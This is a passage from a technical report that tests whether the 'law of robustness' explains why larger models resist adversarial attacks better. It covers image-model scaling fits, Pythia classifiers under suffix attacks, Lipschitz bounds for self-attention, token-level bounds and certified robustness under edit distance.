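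where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows, while the third never changes. Each reduction of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to about 0.75 percentage points of accuracy under attack. The table shows what the formula implies for tenfold increases.

| Tenfold increase | Gain in accuracy under attack |
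|---|---|
| Parameters, from 30 million to 300 million | 3.4 points |
| Parameters, from 300 million to 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2.0 points |
| Images, from 10 million to 100 million | 7.5 points |
| Computation, from 10^20 to 10^21 operations, divided optimally | 3.7 points |

Each tenfold increase in parameters brings only 58% as much improvement as the one before. The best way to use ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the data set about three times as large.

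A developer with a fixed amount of computation can therefore do better with a smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using as much computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. They also estimate that halving a network from its optimal size adds only about 10% to the computation needed to reach the same loss.

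But when Bartoldson and colleagues trained their smallest network on large sets of good images, it did worse than the formula predicted, apparently because it was too small to benefit from the extra data. They left such runs out of the main fit, though including them barely changes the estimated effect of size.

Even with an infinitely large network and data set, the constant term of 0.48 would limit accuracy to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people would also score about 90%, because some attacks altered the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Their human study had only three participants, all from the research team. They estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

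The law of robustness probably does not explain why larger networks did better in this study. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so they had little chance to memorise label noise. If they did not fit the data below the noise level, the law places no limit on their smoothness. The theorem by Li and colleagues on robust generalisation fits the result better. In their setting, a small network fails because it cannot represent a complicated robust boundary, even when every label is correct.

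### Comparing existing models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a much larger effect of size. They tested 36 existing image models, with about 20 million to 3 billion parameters, and fitted the average attack success rate as

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

A tenfold increase in size thus goes with a rate 13.4 percentage points lower.

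This number can't be compared with the three or four points above. The 36 models had no adversarial training, so the fit describes robustness from ordinary training. The attacks were also much less targeted. They included random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, blurring and similar corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects. None used the model's gradients to search for its weaknesses, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trend would hold for attacks that do.

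The models also differed in architecture, training method and data. Those with more parameters had usually trained on more images (correlation 0.59). In a second fit that included both factors, a tenfold increase in size accounted for 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data for only 0.5. But that fit left out data quality and model design, which can matter as much as size. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, whereas the formula gives 30% for a model of its size. That difference is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in parameters.

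The four DINOv2 models, which range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, allow a cleaner comparison because they belong to one family and all used the same collection of 142 million images. The larger ones were more robust. This is evidence that size improves robustness to natural changes in images, but it does not show that size makes adversarial training work better.

### Why training can miss a robust solution

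Training may not produce a robust function even when the network is able to compute one. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others, and it can favour fragile ones.

For example, suppose each input has 101 numbers. In a positive example, the first number is 1 and the other 100 are 0.2. In a negative example, these values are −1 and −0.2. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.3. A network that uses only the first number is safe, because the attack can lower it only from 1 to 0.7.

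Gradient descent finds a different solution. Take a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms, and start with all weights very close to zero. Each update changes a neuron's incoming weights by a multiple of the training inputs, which all lie along the direction (1, 0.2, …, 0.2). After training, the network's answer therefore depends almost entirely on the sum

$$s = x_1 + 0.2\,(x_2 + \dots + x_{101})$$

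For a positive example, s is 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 5. The attack lowers it by 0.3 × (1 + 100 × 0.2) = 6.3, to −1.3, which flips the answer. Making the network wider doesn't help, because the new neurons learn the same direction.

Adversarial training corrects this. The attack turns a positive example into 0.7 followed by 100 copies of −0.1. Training the network to label this input "positive" reduces its reliance on the last 100 numbers, so the first number comes to determine the answer. In this example, the improvement comes from the training objective and does not depend on the number of parameters.

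Results for more general models are mixed. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli that enough parameters do lead to a smooth fit in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. The proof also shows that this fails in a random-features model, where the first layer keeps its random starting weights. They also cite a 2025 finding by Jingwei Li and colleagues that gradient descent favours classifiers with few separate decision regions. Such classifiers tend to have larger distances to the boundary. Von Berg and colleagues say it is still unclear whether gradient descent generally favours larger distances.

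### Robust overfitting

*Does Order Matter* describes a problem called robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the loss on attacked training inputs keeps falling, but performance on attacked new inputs can get worse. Training on a fresh supply of synthetic images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, makes this less likely because the network rarely sees the same image twice.

Label noise guarantees part of this gap, and the bounds from the previous section imply that this part is larger for smoother models. In the earlier example, with a noise level of 0.36, a training error of 0.06 and attacks of radius 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06 when the Lipschitz constant L is 3, 0.16 when it is 2 and 0.24 when it is 1. A large network that has memorised noisy labels smoothly can therefore look much more robust on its training data than it is.

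Attacks need not make it fundamentally harder for a smooth model to generalize. When an attacker can move an input by up to r, the worst loss comes from either the highest or the lowest value that the model takes within that radius. Across all inputs, these highest and lowest values define two new functions with Lipschitz constants no larger than L, and the loss under attack is the larger of their two ordinary losses. *Does Order Matter* uses this to prove that attacks at most double a standard bound on how well the whole class of such functions can match random noise.

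From this, the paper recovers the minimum Lipschitz constant of about n^(1/d) that Wu and colleagues found for n points in d dimensions. A finer analysis, restricted to functions with a small loss under attack, gives a bound that also depends on the attack radius. The number of parameters doesn't appear in either argument. The arguments connect smoothness with robust generalization, but don't show that a larger network generalizes better under attack.

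von Berg and colleagues provide a link that does involve model size. For a finite class F of classifiers whose average distance to the decision boundary is at least S, they prove that the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most about

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\;\; \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{\log|F|}{nd}},\;\; e^{-dS^2/8}\right\}$$

ignoring constants. The bound concerns ordinary errors, but one can combine it with the distances to get a result for attacks. If a classifier is right on 95% of new inputs, and 90% of new inputs are more than r from the boundary, then at least 85% satisfy both conditions and resist any attack of radius r.

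The bound depends on the number of parameters through log|F|, and at a given average distance, the guarantee is weaker for larger networks. When the middle term is the largest, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 3.2 times the average distance for the same guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the distance levelled off as the networks grew, so the guarantee eventually weakens with size, although accuracy on new images also levelled off and did not collapse.

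## What does the theory predict for the language-model experiments?

For the Pythia experiments, the law of robustness predicts anything from no effect of size to a sixfold difference in the minimum Lipschitz constant. The prediction depends mainly on the dimension d, which has no agreed value for text. Defensible values range from 15 to more than 2 million. The law also assumes that the models have fitted noise in the labels, and some of the tasks contain almost none.

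The calculation below is this report's own, not one made by Howe and colleagues or by Bubeck and Sellke. It sets the law's unknown constants to 1.

### Putting Pythia into the formula

According to the law, the minimum Lipschitz constant is about √(nd/p). In 2025, Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (p), each on 20,000 ordinary texts (n).

If the inputs have length 1 and the labels are +1 and −1, any function that fits both labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, however many parameters it has. The law therefore adds a restriction only when √(nd/p) exceeds 1, or equivalently when d exceeds p/n. This threshold is 380 for the smallest model and 580,000 for the largest.

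The table shows the minimum Lipschitz constant for three choices of d.

| Parameters | Numbers per token | d = 15 to 150 | d = 500 | d = 500 × numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 128 | 0.20–0.63 | 1.1 | 13 |
| 44.7 million | 512 | 0.08–0.26 | 0.47 | 11 |
| 909 million | 2,048 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.10 | 4.7 |
| 11.6 billion | 5,120 | 0.005–0.016 | 0.03 | 2.1 |

Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for handwritten digits. That range may be wrong for emails, but if it is roughly right, the minimum is below 1 for every model, and the law gives no reason to expect larger models to be more robust.

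This hardly changes if we count one dimension per token for a text of 500 tokens. The smallest model's value is just above 1, and the other models' values are below 1.

The last column treats the input as the 500 embeddings the model receives, placed end to end. The minimum is now above 1 for every model, and it falls about sixfold, from 13 for the smallest model to 2.1 for the largest. The largest model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but d also grows 40-fold in this column, which offsets much of the effect of the added parameters. If d were the same for all models, the minimum would fall 39-fold.

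A formula shows why. Apart from its token embeddings, a model like Pythia has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is the length of an embedding. With d = 500 × width, this gives

$$\frac{nd}{p} \approx \frac{n \times 500 \times \text{width}}{12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2} = \frac{500\,n}{12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}}$$

Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters but only halves nd/p.

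This choice of d is hard to defend, though. All the models read the same emails, and using longer vectors to represent each word doesn't make those emails vary in more ways. A value of d that depends only on the text would be more natural. If d were 10,000, for example, the minimum would be 5.1 for the smallest model and 0.13 for the largest. The law would then restrict only models with fewer than 200 million parameters.

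### What a higher minimum would mean for adversarial training

Adversarial training pushes models towards smoother functions, at least around the training texts. A small model might then reach the law's minimum while a larger one continued to improve. This is the most favourable reading of the law as an explanation of the size effect, and it predicts that small models level off at a higher attack success rate than larger ones.

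The 2024 experiment seemed to show this, but in 2025 even the model with 7.6 million parameters reached an attack success rate below 5%. Either the minimum steepness required by the law was too low to matter, or the small models were steep in places that the attacks didn't reach, and both explanations are consistent with the law.

The better-supported finding, that larger models need fewer attacked examples, is outside the law's scope. The law limits which functions can fit a given data set, whereas this finding is about how many examples a model needs to find one.

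### Checking the other inputs

The length of 500 tokens is an assumption. Howe and colleagues capped prompts at 1,000 tokens, so using the true average could raise the figures in the last two columns by a factor of at most 1.4. The figures should be much lower for some tasks. In WordLength, only the two words being compared change between prompts, so the fixed instructions add tokens without adding dimensions.

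Adversarial training also adds 200 attacked texts per round, so the smallest model has 32,000 texts available after 60 rounds and the largest has 21,000 after 5. This raises the minimum by 26% for the smallest model and 2% for the largest. However, the law assumes independent inputs, and each attacked text is a copy of an ordinary one with a new suffix, so the original 20,000 is probably the better figure.

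In the 2024 experiment, n was only 2,000 before the first attack. Since the minimum grows with √n, it was about 3.2 times lower than in the 2025 experiment. The law therefore predicts that size should matter less in the 2024 experiment, but Howe and colleagues reported a larger effect there. This result runs against the law's prediction but does not refute it, because they changed much else between the two experiments.

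Depth may matter too. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke derive the weaker bound

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}$$

The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and the largest has 36, so the weaker bound, which depends on the number of layers D, would lower the figures of 13 and 2.1 to 5.3 and 0.35. But the factor D almost disappears if the product of the layers' individual Lipschitz constants stays moderate, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no network for which the weaker bound is tight. Their derivation covers only ordinary layers, not the attention layers that language models use.

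The scale of the data also affects the minimum Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data on a sphere of radius r, smaller than 1, behave as if they had dimension d/r² instead of d. If all emails were within 0.1 of their average, an effective dimension of 150 would count as 15,000, and the minimum would be ten times higher. But two emails with opposite labels would then be at most 0.2 apart, so every model would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 10 anyway. The threshold rises by the same factor as the minimum, so the law restricts the same models as before.

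After d, the constants are the largest source of uncertainty. The full formula from the earlier MNIST example includes explicit constants, and using it with the same settings changes the minimum from 13 to about 0.006. The table is therefore useful only for checking whether the law could explain a size effect if its true constants were close to 1.

### Which parameters count

The smallest Pythia classifier has 7.6 million parameters. About 6.4 million of them are in the token table, which stores an embedding of 128 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the other 1.2 million or so process the text. In the largest model, the token table holds about 2% of the parameters.

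The embedding table should be counted if the input is the text, because looking up the embeddings is then part of the function. If the input is the list of embeddings, as in the last column above, the function starts after the lookup and the table should be left out. Leaving it out raises the minimum for the smallest model from 13 to 33, while the minimum for the largest stays at 2.1, so the predicted gap grows from sixfold to almost sixteenfold.

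Leaving out the embedding table also matters when d is small. With 1.2 million parameters and d = 150, the minimum for the smallest model is 1.6 instead of 0.63, so the law would restrict that model slightly. Part of the table is irrelevant even when the input is text, because embeddings of tokens that never occur in the emails can't help fit the labels.

One might also object that fine-tuning begins from pretrained weights and may move them only a little, so that most of the parameters are not really free. This changes less than one might expect. In the full theorem, Bubeck and Sellke multiply p by

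$$\log\left(1 + \frac{60\,WJ}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where W again measures the region that the weights can reach, and J the sensitivity of the output to the weights. With WJ = 1 million and ε = 1, the logarithm is 17.9. To move an output from −1 to +1, fine-tuning needs WJ to be at least 2, which gives a logarithm of 4.8. Restricting the weights to a small region around their pretrained values therefore reduces the effective count by a factor of less than four and at most doubles the minimum.

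Freezing weights makes a much larger difference. Developers often leave a pretrained model unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. If the labels are new to the pretrained model, the frozen weights don't depend on them. The frozen weights therefore count as fixed in the proof's counting argument, and p is the number of weights in the adapter alone.

A common type of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 have 2 × 8 × 5,120 = 81,920 entries. Adding one such pair to each of the 36 layers of the largest Pythia model, which has 11.6 billion parameters, gives about 2.9 million trainable parameters. With d = 500, the minimum Lipschitz constant is then 1.8, compared with 1.1 for the smallest model with all its weights trainable, so by this count the largest model is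 more restricted.

A researcher could test this by attaching adapters with the same number of parameters to frozen models of different sizes and training only the adapters on attacked texts. For a fixed d, the law gives every model the same minimum. If the larger models still gained more, the number of trainable parameters could not be the reason.

### Does size matter more when labels are noisy?

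The law applies only to models that fit their training labels below the noise level, so its predictions should differ between tasks with clean and noisy labels. In high dimensions, Bubeck and Sellke prove a sharper version:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Training error can't be negative, so ε is at most σ². The factor in front of the square root is therefore at most σ, and the bound gets weaker as the noise decreases.

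If each label of +1 or −1 has probability q of being wrong, σ² is 4q(1 − q). For real tasks q is unknown, but Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the error rate of a reasonably good model. On spam, the Pythia models are wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, which gives a σ of 0.20 to 0.28. On Helpful, they are wrong about 29% to 39% of the time, which gives a σ of 0.91 to 0.98.

Multiplying the last column of the first table by σ gives the minimum for a model that fits every label exactly.

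| Task | σ | Smallest Pythia model | Largest Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.20–0.28 | 2.6–3.6 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Helpful | 0.91–0.98 | 12–13 | 1.9–2.1 |

Because no model that fits both labels can go below 1, the predicted gap between the two sizes is at most 3.6-fold on spam but about sixfold on Helpful. With d = 500, the law would not restrict any model on spam, and would restrict only the smallest model on Helpful, and only slightly. Under either choice of d, size should matter more for Helpful than for spam.

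The closest available comparison is on Harmless, a similar task. Howe and colleagues report in the final version that Qwen2.5 models of all sizes improved at comparable rates on Harmless, just as Pythia models did on spam. So size did not have a larger effect on the rate of improvement in the noisier task. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the Qwen2.5 models used for adversarial training differ in size by a factor of only 14. For a fixed d, the minimum would fall by a factor of 3.7 over that range, compared with 39 over the full range of Pythia models.

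One result on Harmless does fit the law. The smallest Qwen2.5 model failed there when the attacker moved the optimised tokens, although it resisted the same attack on spam. But it may have failed for lack of ability rather than because it had memorised noisy labels.

The tasks with no label noise are more informative. In PasswordMatch and WordLength, a program writes the prompts and computes the correct answers, so σ is zero and the law sets no minimum above the ordinary one. In 2024, Howe and colleagues found that larger models still became robust faster on these tasks, much as they did on spam and film reviews, and label noise can't have caused this. The models' own mistakes (their accuracy was only guaranteed to be above 83%) shouldn't be counted as noise either, because they reflect what the models had not yet learned, and a model that learned the rule would have no noise left to memorise.

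An intermediate version of the study measured how quickly the attack success rate on undefended models rose as the attacker ran more steps of GCG. The rate generally rose more slowly for larger models on Helpful and Harmless, while size made little difference on PasswordMatch and WordLength. That pattern agrees with the law, but the rate also rose more slowly for larger models on spam, even though spam has little noise. PasswordMatch and WordLength also have short, simple inputs, so a low d could equally explain why size made little difference there.

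Noise is a poor predictor of how easy a task is to attack. Against undefended models, Howe and colleagues used ten GCG steps on spam, film reviews and PasswordMatch, but only two on the noisy tasks, Helpful and Harmless, and on WordLength, which has no noise.

### Did the models fit the noise?

These predictions depend on the models having memorised at least some of the noise. Howe and colleagues report accuracy on held-out texts, which doesn't show whether they did. A model that is right on 61% of new Helpful examples might be right on 65% of its training examples or on all of them, and the law restricts it only if its training error is below the noise level.

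Fine-tuning made three passes through the ordinary texts, and adversarial training then made a few through the attacked ones. According to the published schedule, adversarial training of the smallest model drew 46,800 attacked texts from a pool that grew to 12,000, so each text was used 3.9 times on average. For the largest model, it drew 2,800 from a pool that grew to 1,000, or 2.8 times each. So few passes may not be enough for a model, especially a small one, to memorise arbitrary labels.

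However, the preference for recent and high-loss texts did favour memorisation. Howe and colleagues sampled texts using a combined ranking, in which a text 140 places higher was about twice as likely to be chosen. On a noisy task, texts with wrong labels tend to have a high loss, so they would be sampled more often. If small models do memorise noise during adversarial training, they are most likely to do so on such a task. Measuring the training error on Helpful at each model size would show whether the law applies there.

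### Are language models overparameterised?

von Berg and colleagues suggest that their version of the law may help explain why language models generalize well. They acknowledge that recent research recommends balancing model size against the amount of data, but say that current models still operate "deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime". By this they mean that the models have enough capacity to reach a training loss near zero.

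This does not hold for pretraining, where these models have more labels than parameters. A language model learns to predict every token in its training text, so each token acts as a label. The largest Pythia model has about 26 training tokens per parameter. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has about 36,000, based on Howe and colleagues' estimate of its training data.

Such models can't reach a loss near zero because their parameters can't store enough information. Suppose each token contains, on average, 2 bits of information that nobody could predict from the preceding text. Twenty-six tokens then contain 52 bits, which is more than a 32-bit parameter can store. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the total is 72,000 bits per parameter. Models this size have to leave most of the unpredictable part of their pretraining text unlearned.

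Fine-tuning reverses the proportions. With 20,000 labels, the smallest Pythia model has 380 parameters per label and the largest has 580,000. The labels contain at most 20,000 bits, which would fit into 625 parameters of 32 bits each. The description by von Berg and colleagues is correct for fine-tuning in the sense that every model has far more parameters than labels.

But smooth fitting may require nd parameters rather than n. With d = 150, nd is 3 million, and even the smallest model has enough. With d = 10,000, nd is 200 million, and the models with 7.6 million and 44.7 million parameters have too few. So a model that is too small to memorise its pretraining text can be large enough to memorise its fine-tuning labels, but not large enough to memorise them smoothly.

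The distinction matters for the size effect because larger Pythia models start fine-tuning with better language skills from pretraining. The law of robustness does not explain that advantage, since the models were far from memorising the noise in their pretraining text.

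## What fails when the inputs are words instead of points in continuous space?

The law of robustness concerns continuous inputs, which an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest change to a text is replacing, adding or removing one token, and the suffix attacks in Howe and colleagues' experiments add ten or more. A model can therefore be smooth around every training text and still fail against suffixes, or be very steep and resist them all. A version of the law holds for tokens, but it is too weak to rule out a robust classifier at any size Howe and colleagues tested.

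### Isolated texts and large moves

Images are nearly continuous. Each colour value has 256 levels, and an attacker who can change it by up to 3% of its range in either direction has about 17 to choose from. Token embeddings can be much further apart. Placing a text's embeddings end to end gives a point in a high-dimensional space. If every embedding has length 1 and the two closest in the vocabulary are 0.5 apart, a ball of radius 0.4 around that point contains no other text.

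Adding a ten-token suffix moves the point far outside this ball. If the empty positions after the text count as zeros, the distance is √10, or about 3.2, which is eight times the radius. A similar rule holds for replacements. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) proves that replacing k tokens moves the point by at most √k times the largest distance between two embeddings.

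A model can be smooth inside the ball without resisting suffixes, and vice versa. For example, suppose a language has two tokens, "prize" with embedding 1 and "meeting" with embedding −1, and two filters answer "spam" when their score is positive.

- **Smooth but vulnerable.** This filter adds up all the embeddings, so "prize prize prize" scores 3. An attacker who can move the three embeddings by a total distance of 0.5 lowers the score by at most 0.5 × √3, or about 0.9, and the answer stays the same. An attacker who appends "meeting" ten times lowers the score to −7.
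- **Steep but resistant.** This filter reads only the first token's embedding, z, and computes z + 5 sin(2πz). The sine is zero at both tokens, so "prize" scores 1 and "meeting" scores −1. Moving z from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score to −2.0 and flips the answer, but no token has the embedding 0.9. No suffix can flip the answer, because the filter ignores everything after the first token.

The steep filter has a Lipschitz constant of about 32 over all real numbers. Over the two actual tokens, its score changes by 2 across a distance of 2, so the constant is 1. A large Lipschitz constant may therefore come entirely from points that don't correspond to any text.

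A small enough constant over the whole space would also protect against suffixes. In the earlier Pythia calculation, every text had length 1, so adding ten tokens to 500 moves a text by √(10/500), or about 0.14. The highest minimum constant calculated for the largest model was 2.1, at which the score could change by at most 0.3, too little to overcome a margin of 1. For the smallest model it was 13, at which the score could change by up to 1.8. But both figures depend on a value of d that is hard to justify, and a trained model's constant can be far above the minimum.

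### How much control tokens give an attacker

Restricting attackers to real tokens is itself a strong defence. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, used two attacks to try to make Pythia models continue a random text with a particular random sequence of tokens. One attack changed the embeddings of the first few tokens by any amount. The other replaced the tokens themselves, trying the whole vocabulary at each position in turn.

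In the 70-million-parameter model, an attacker could determine about 24 output tokens by changing a single input embedding. An attacker limited to replacing tokens had to replace about eight to determine one output token. Most of this difference comes from the amount of information the attacker controls. An embedding in this model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, whereas choosing one of 50,304 tokens takes only 15.6 bits.

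| | Changing embeddings | Replacing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker controls per position | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens determined per position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

Tokens therefore give an attacker more control per bit than embeddings do. Fort chose each token without revisiting earlier choices, so a better search might need fewer than eight.

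A spam filter outputs a single bit, and an attacker who adds a ten-token suffix controls 156 bits of input. If the ratio of 8.3 input bits per controlled output bit also held for classifiers, the suffix could control about 19 bits of output. Forcing a model to produce a random continuation is a different task from flipping a label, but the estimate suggests why such short suffixes can work.

Larger models did not resist the embedding attack better. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 15 to 25 input bits per output bit, with no steady trend. By changing one embedding, the attacker could control 24 output tokens in the smallest model and 105 in the largest, mainly because the larger model's embeddings contain more numbers. None of these models had adversarial training. Since the attacker could change embeddings by any amount, the experiment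 is also weak evidence of how smooth the models are.

### How steep self-attention can be

Language models such as Pythia are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through self-attention. At each position, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from all the positions it can read, giving more weight to those that match that position's own vector. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long.

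A simplified layer with three positions shows why. Let the vectors be single numbers, 0, R and −R, and let each weight be proportional to the exponential of the product of two of them. The first position gives all three equal weight, so its average is 0. If its own number rises slightly above 0, weight shifts from −R to R, and the average rises at a rate of

$$\frac{1 + 2R^2}{3}$$

This is 1 when R is 1, 67 when R is 10 and 6,667 when R is 100.

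An infinite constant does not contradict the law of robustness, which only sets a minimum. In practice the inputs are bounded anyway. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Normalisation layers also rescale the vectors before they reach self-attention. For vectors of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a layer with a single set of attention weights is at most

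$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4T+1)+T}$$

where T is the number of tokens, and ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ measure how much the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector. The bound grows roughly as √T. The worst case can occur when every position gives nearly all its weight to the same token. A change to that token then reaches all T outputs, and the output as a whole moves √T times as far as any one of them. A looser bound, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) list in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, grows roughly as T².

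Self-attention is less steep on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured layers of BERT, an older language model, on texts of up to 100 tokens and found that steepness grew at a rate closer to the fourth root of T. At that rate, going from 10 tokens to 100 makes a layer about 1.8 times as steep, compared with 3.2 times under the √T rule. In the pretrained GPT-2 model, however, steepness sometimes grew faster than √T, apparently because longer texts also produced longer vectors.

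How strongly a layer responds to small changes in its input also depends on how it distributes its attention, so the same layer can be very sensitive on one text and barely sensitive on another. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) bounds this sensitivity using a factor for how quickly the attention weights can shift. The factor is 0 when a position gives all its weight to one token, 1/2 when it divides the weight equally between two, and 1/T when it spreads the weight evenly over all T tokens.

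These bounds are for single layers, and multiplying them gives an enormous bound for a whole model. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained modified transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of their weights. A model with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

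The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, so the constrained model stayed far from its worst case. But there is still no way to tell how close a capable language model comes to the minimum that the law sets.

A different transformer design can give better guarantees. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes one whose output changes by no more than the token it is processing, as long as the surrounding text stays fixed. But a suffix changes the surrounding text, and the change in output is then still bounded, but the bound can be larger than the change in input.

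### Isoperimetry for tokens

The original law also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Text is not known to have this property, and even a sequence of independent random tokens can lack it.

Suppose a text consists of 10,000 tokens with embeddings of 1 or −1, each chosen by a coin flip. Let f be the distance from a text to the nearest one without a majority of 1s. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving a text changes its distance to any other text by at most the distance moved. For about half of all texts, f is 0. A typical text in the other half might have 100 more 1s than −1s. Removing that majority requires changing 50 tokens by 2 each, a distance of 2 × √50, or about 14.

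When the texts are scaled to length 1, f is 0 for half of them and often around 0.14 for the rest. If isoperimetry held in 10,000 dimensions, f would typically differ by only about 0.01 between texts. Isoperimetry fails here because changing many tokens at once moves a text only a short distance, by the same √k rule as before.

Wu and colleagues proved a bound of √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded inputs, which avoids this assumption. For the smallest Pythia model, with n = 20,000 training texts and p = 7.6 million parameters, the bound gives a minimum constant of 0.05, which is far too low to restrict anything.

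### A version of the law for tokens

The proof of the law can be adapted to texts by counting changed tokens instead of measuring distances. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that every text has T independent tokens, and that changing any one of them changes the model's output f by at most c. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

$$P\big(f - \mathrm{mean}(f) \ge t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{Tc^2}\right)$$

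and the same limit for values below the mean.

Let the labels be coin flips between 1 and −1. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of these labels, and about half of the n training texts carry that label. The probability that a fixed function fits all of them is at most about

$$\left(e^{-2/(Tc^2)}\right)^{n/2} = e^{-n/(Tc^2)}$$

By the same union bound as in the original proof, some setting of the model's p parameters is likely to fit only if p is at least n/(Tc²), which means

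$$c \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{n}{pT}}$$

For the smallest Pythia model and texts of 500 tokens, the minimum value of c is √(20,000 / (7.6 million × 500)), or about 0.002. A classifier with that value and a margin of 1 would withstand changes to more than 400 of the 500 tokens. The bound would rule out a guarantee against ten changed tokens only if the minimum exceeded 0.1, which happens only in models with fewer than about 4,000 parameters.

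The bound doesn't restrict even the smallest model. Two texts with opposite labels differ in at most 500 tokens, so any function that fits both has to change by at least 2/500, or 0.004, for some token, which is already more than 0.002.

Tokens are not independent as assumed, since "New" makes "York" much more likely, and accounting for this can weaken the bound further. If a text consists of 50 independent phrases of ten tokens each, replacing one phrase can change the output by 10c, and the same calculation lowers the minimum from 0.0023 to 0.0007.

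The closest published results do not measure changes to an input by the number of tokens changed. Von Berg and colleagues allow classifiers whose answers change abruptly, as they do between texts, but still assume that inputs lie in a continuous space and satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* gives a minimum Lipschitz constant for any class of functions, based on how well the class can fit random labels. That approach might carry over to texts, although the paper applies it only to continuous changes.

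### Distances between texts

Two common measures of the distance between texts work by counting changes. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Edit distance suits suffix attacks better because the texts can have different lengths. A text with a ten-token suffix added is at edit distance ten from the original.

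Counting edits and comparing words position by position can give very different distances. Adding "please" before "pay the bill now" takes one edit, but it shifts every later word by one position, so no positions match. Concatenated word embeddings have the same problem, so inserting one word can move the text almost as far as rewriting it.

Counting words instead of recording their positions avoids this. One such method is TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. Catellier and colleagues proved that if no word occurs too often, replacing k of a document's T words changes its TF-IDF representation by at most an amount proportional to k/T. Five replaced words therefore matter less in a long document than in a short one. But word counts ignore order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same representation.

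No distance of this kind fully captures meaning. "A good film" and "not a good film" are one edit apart but should receive opposite labels, so a film-review classifier that never changed its answer after a single edit would get one of them wrong.

### Guarantees against edited text

A certified method proves that no change within a given distance can alter a classifier's answer. LipsLev, the method introduced in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), does this with a Lipschitz constant for edit distance. It calculates how much one edited character can change the output of each layer, then scales the layers so that each edit changes the final margin by at most 1. A text with a margin of 2.4 is then safe against any two edits.

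Abad Rocamora and colleagues' classifier was right on 74.80% of unaltered texts from AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. It was provably right on 38.80% after any one-character edit and on 13.93% after any two. When they tried every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, the classifier actually withstood all of them on 62.07% of texts. That check took about 29 seconds per text, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev.

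The guarantee comes with a large drop in accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a network with ordinary training reached 87.2%, but the calculated bound on how much an edit could change its margin was 129, and none of its answers were guaranteed. With the scaled layers, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and only 7.2% of sentences were provably safe against one edit. Always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%.

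These were small convolutional networks that read individual characters. The method does not yet cover transformers, partly because self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is another obstacle because changing one character can replace one token with several.

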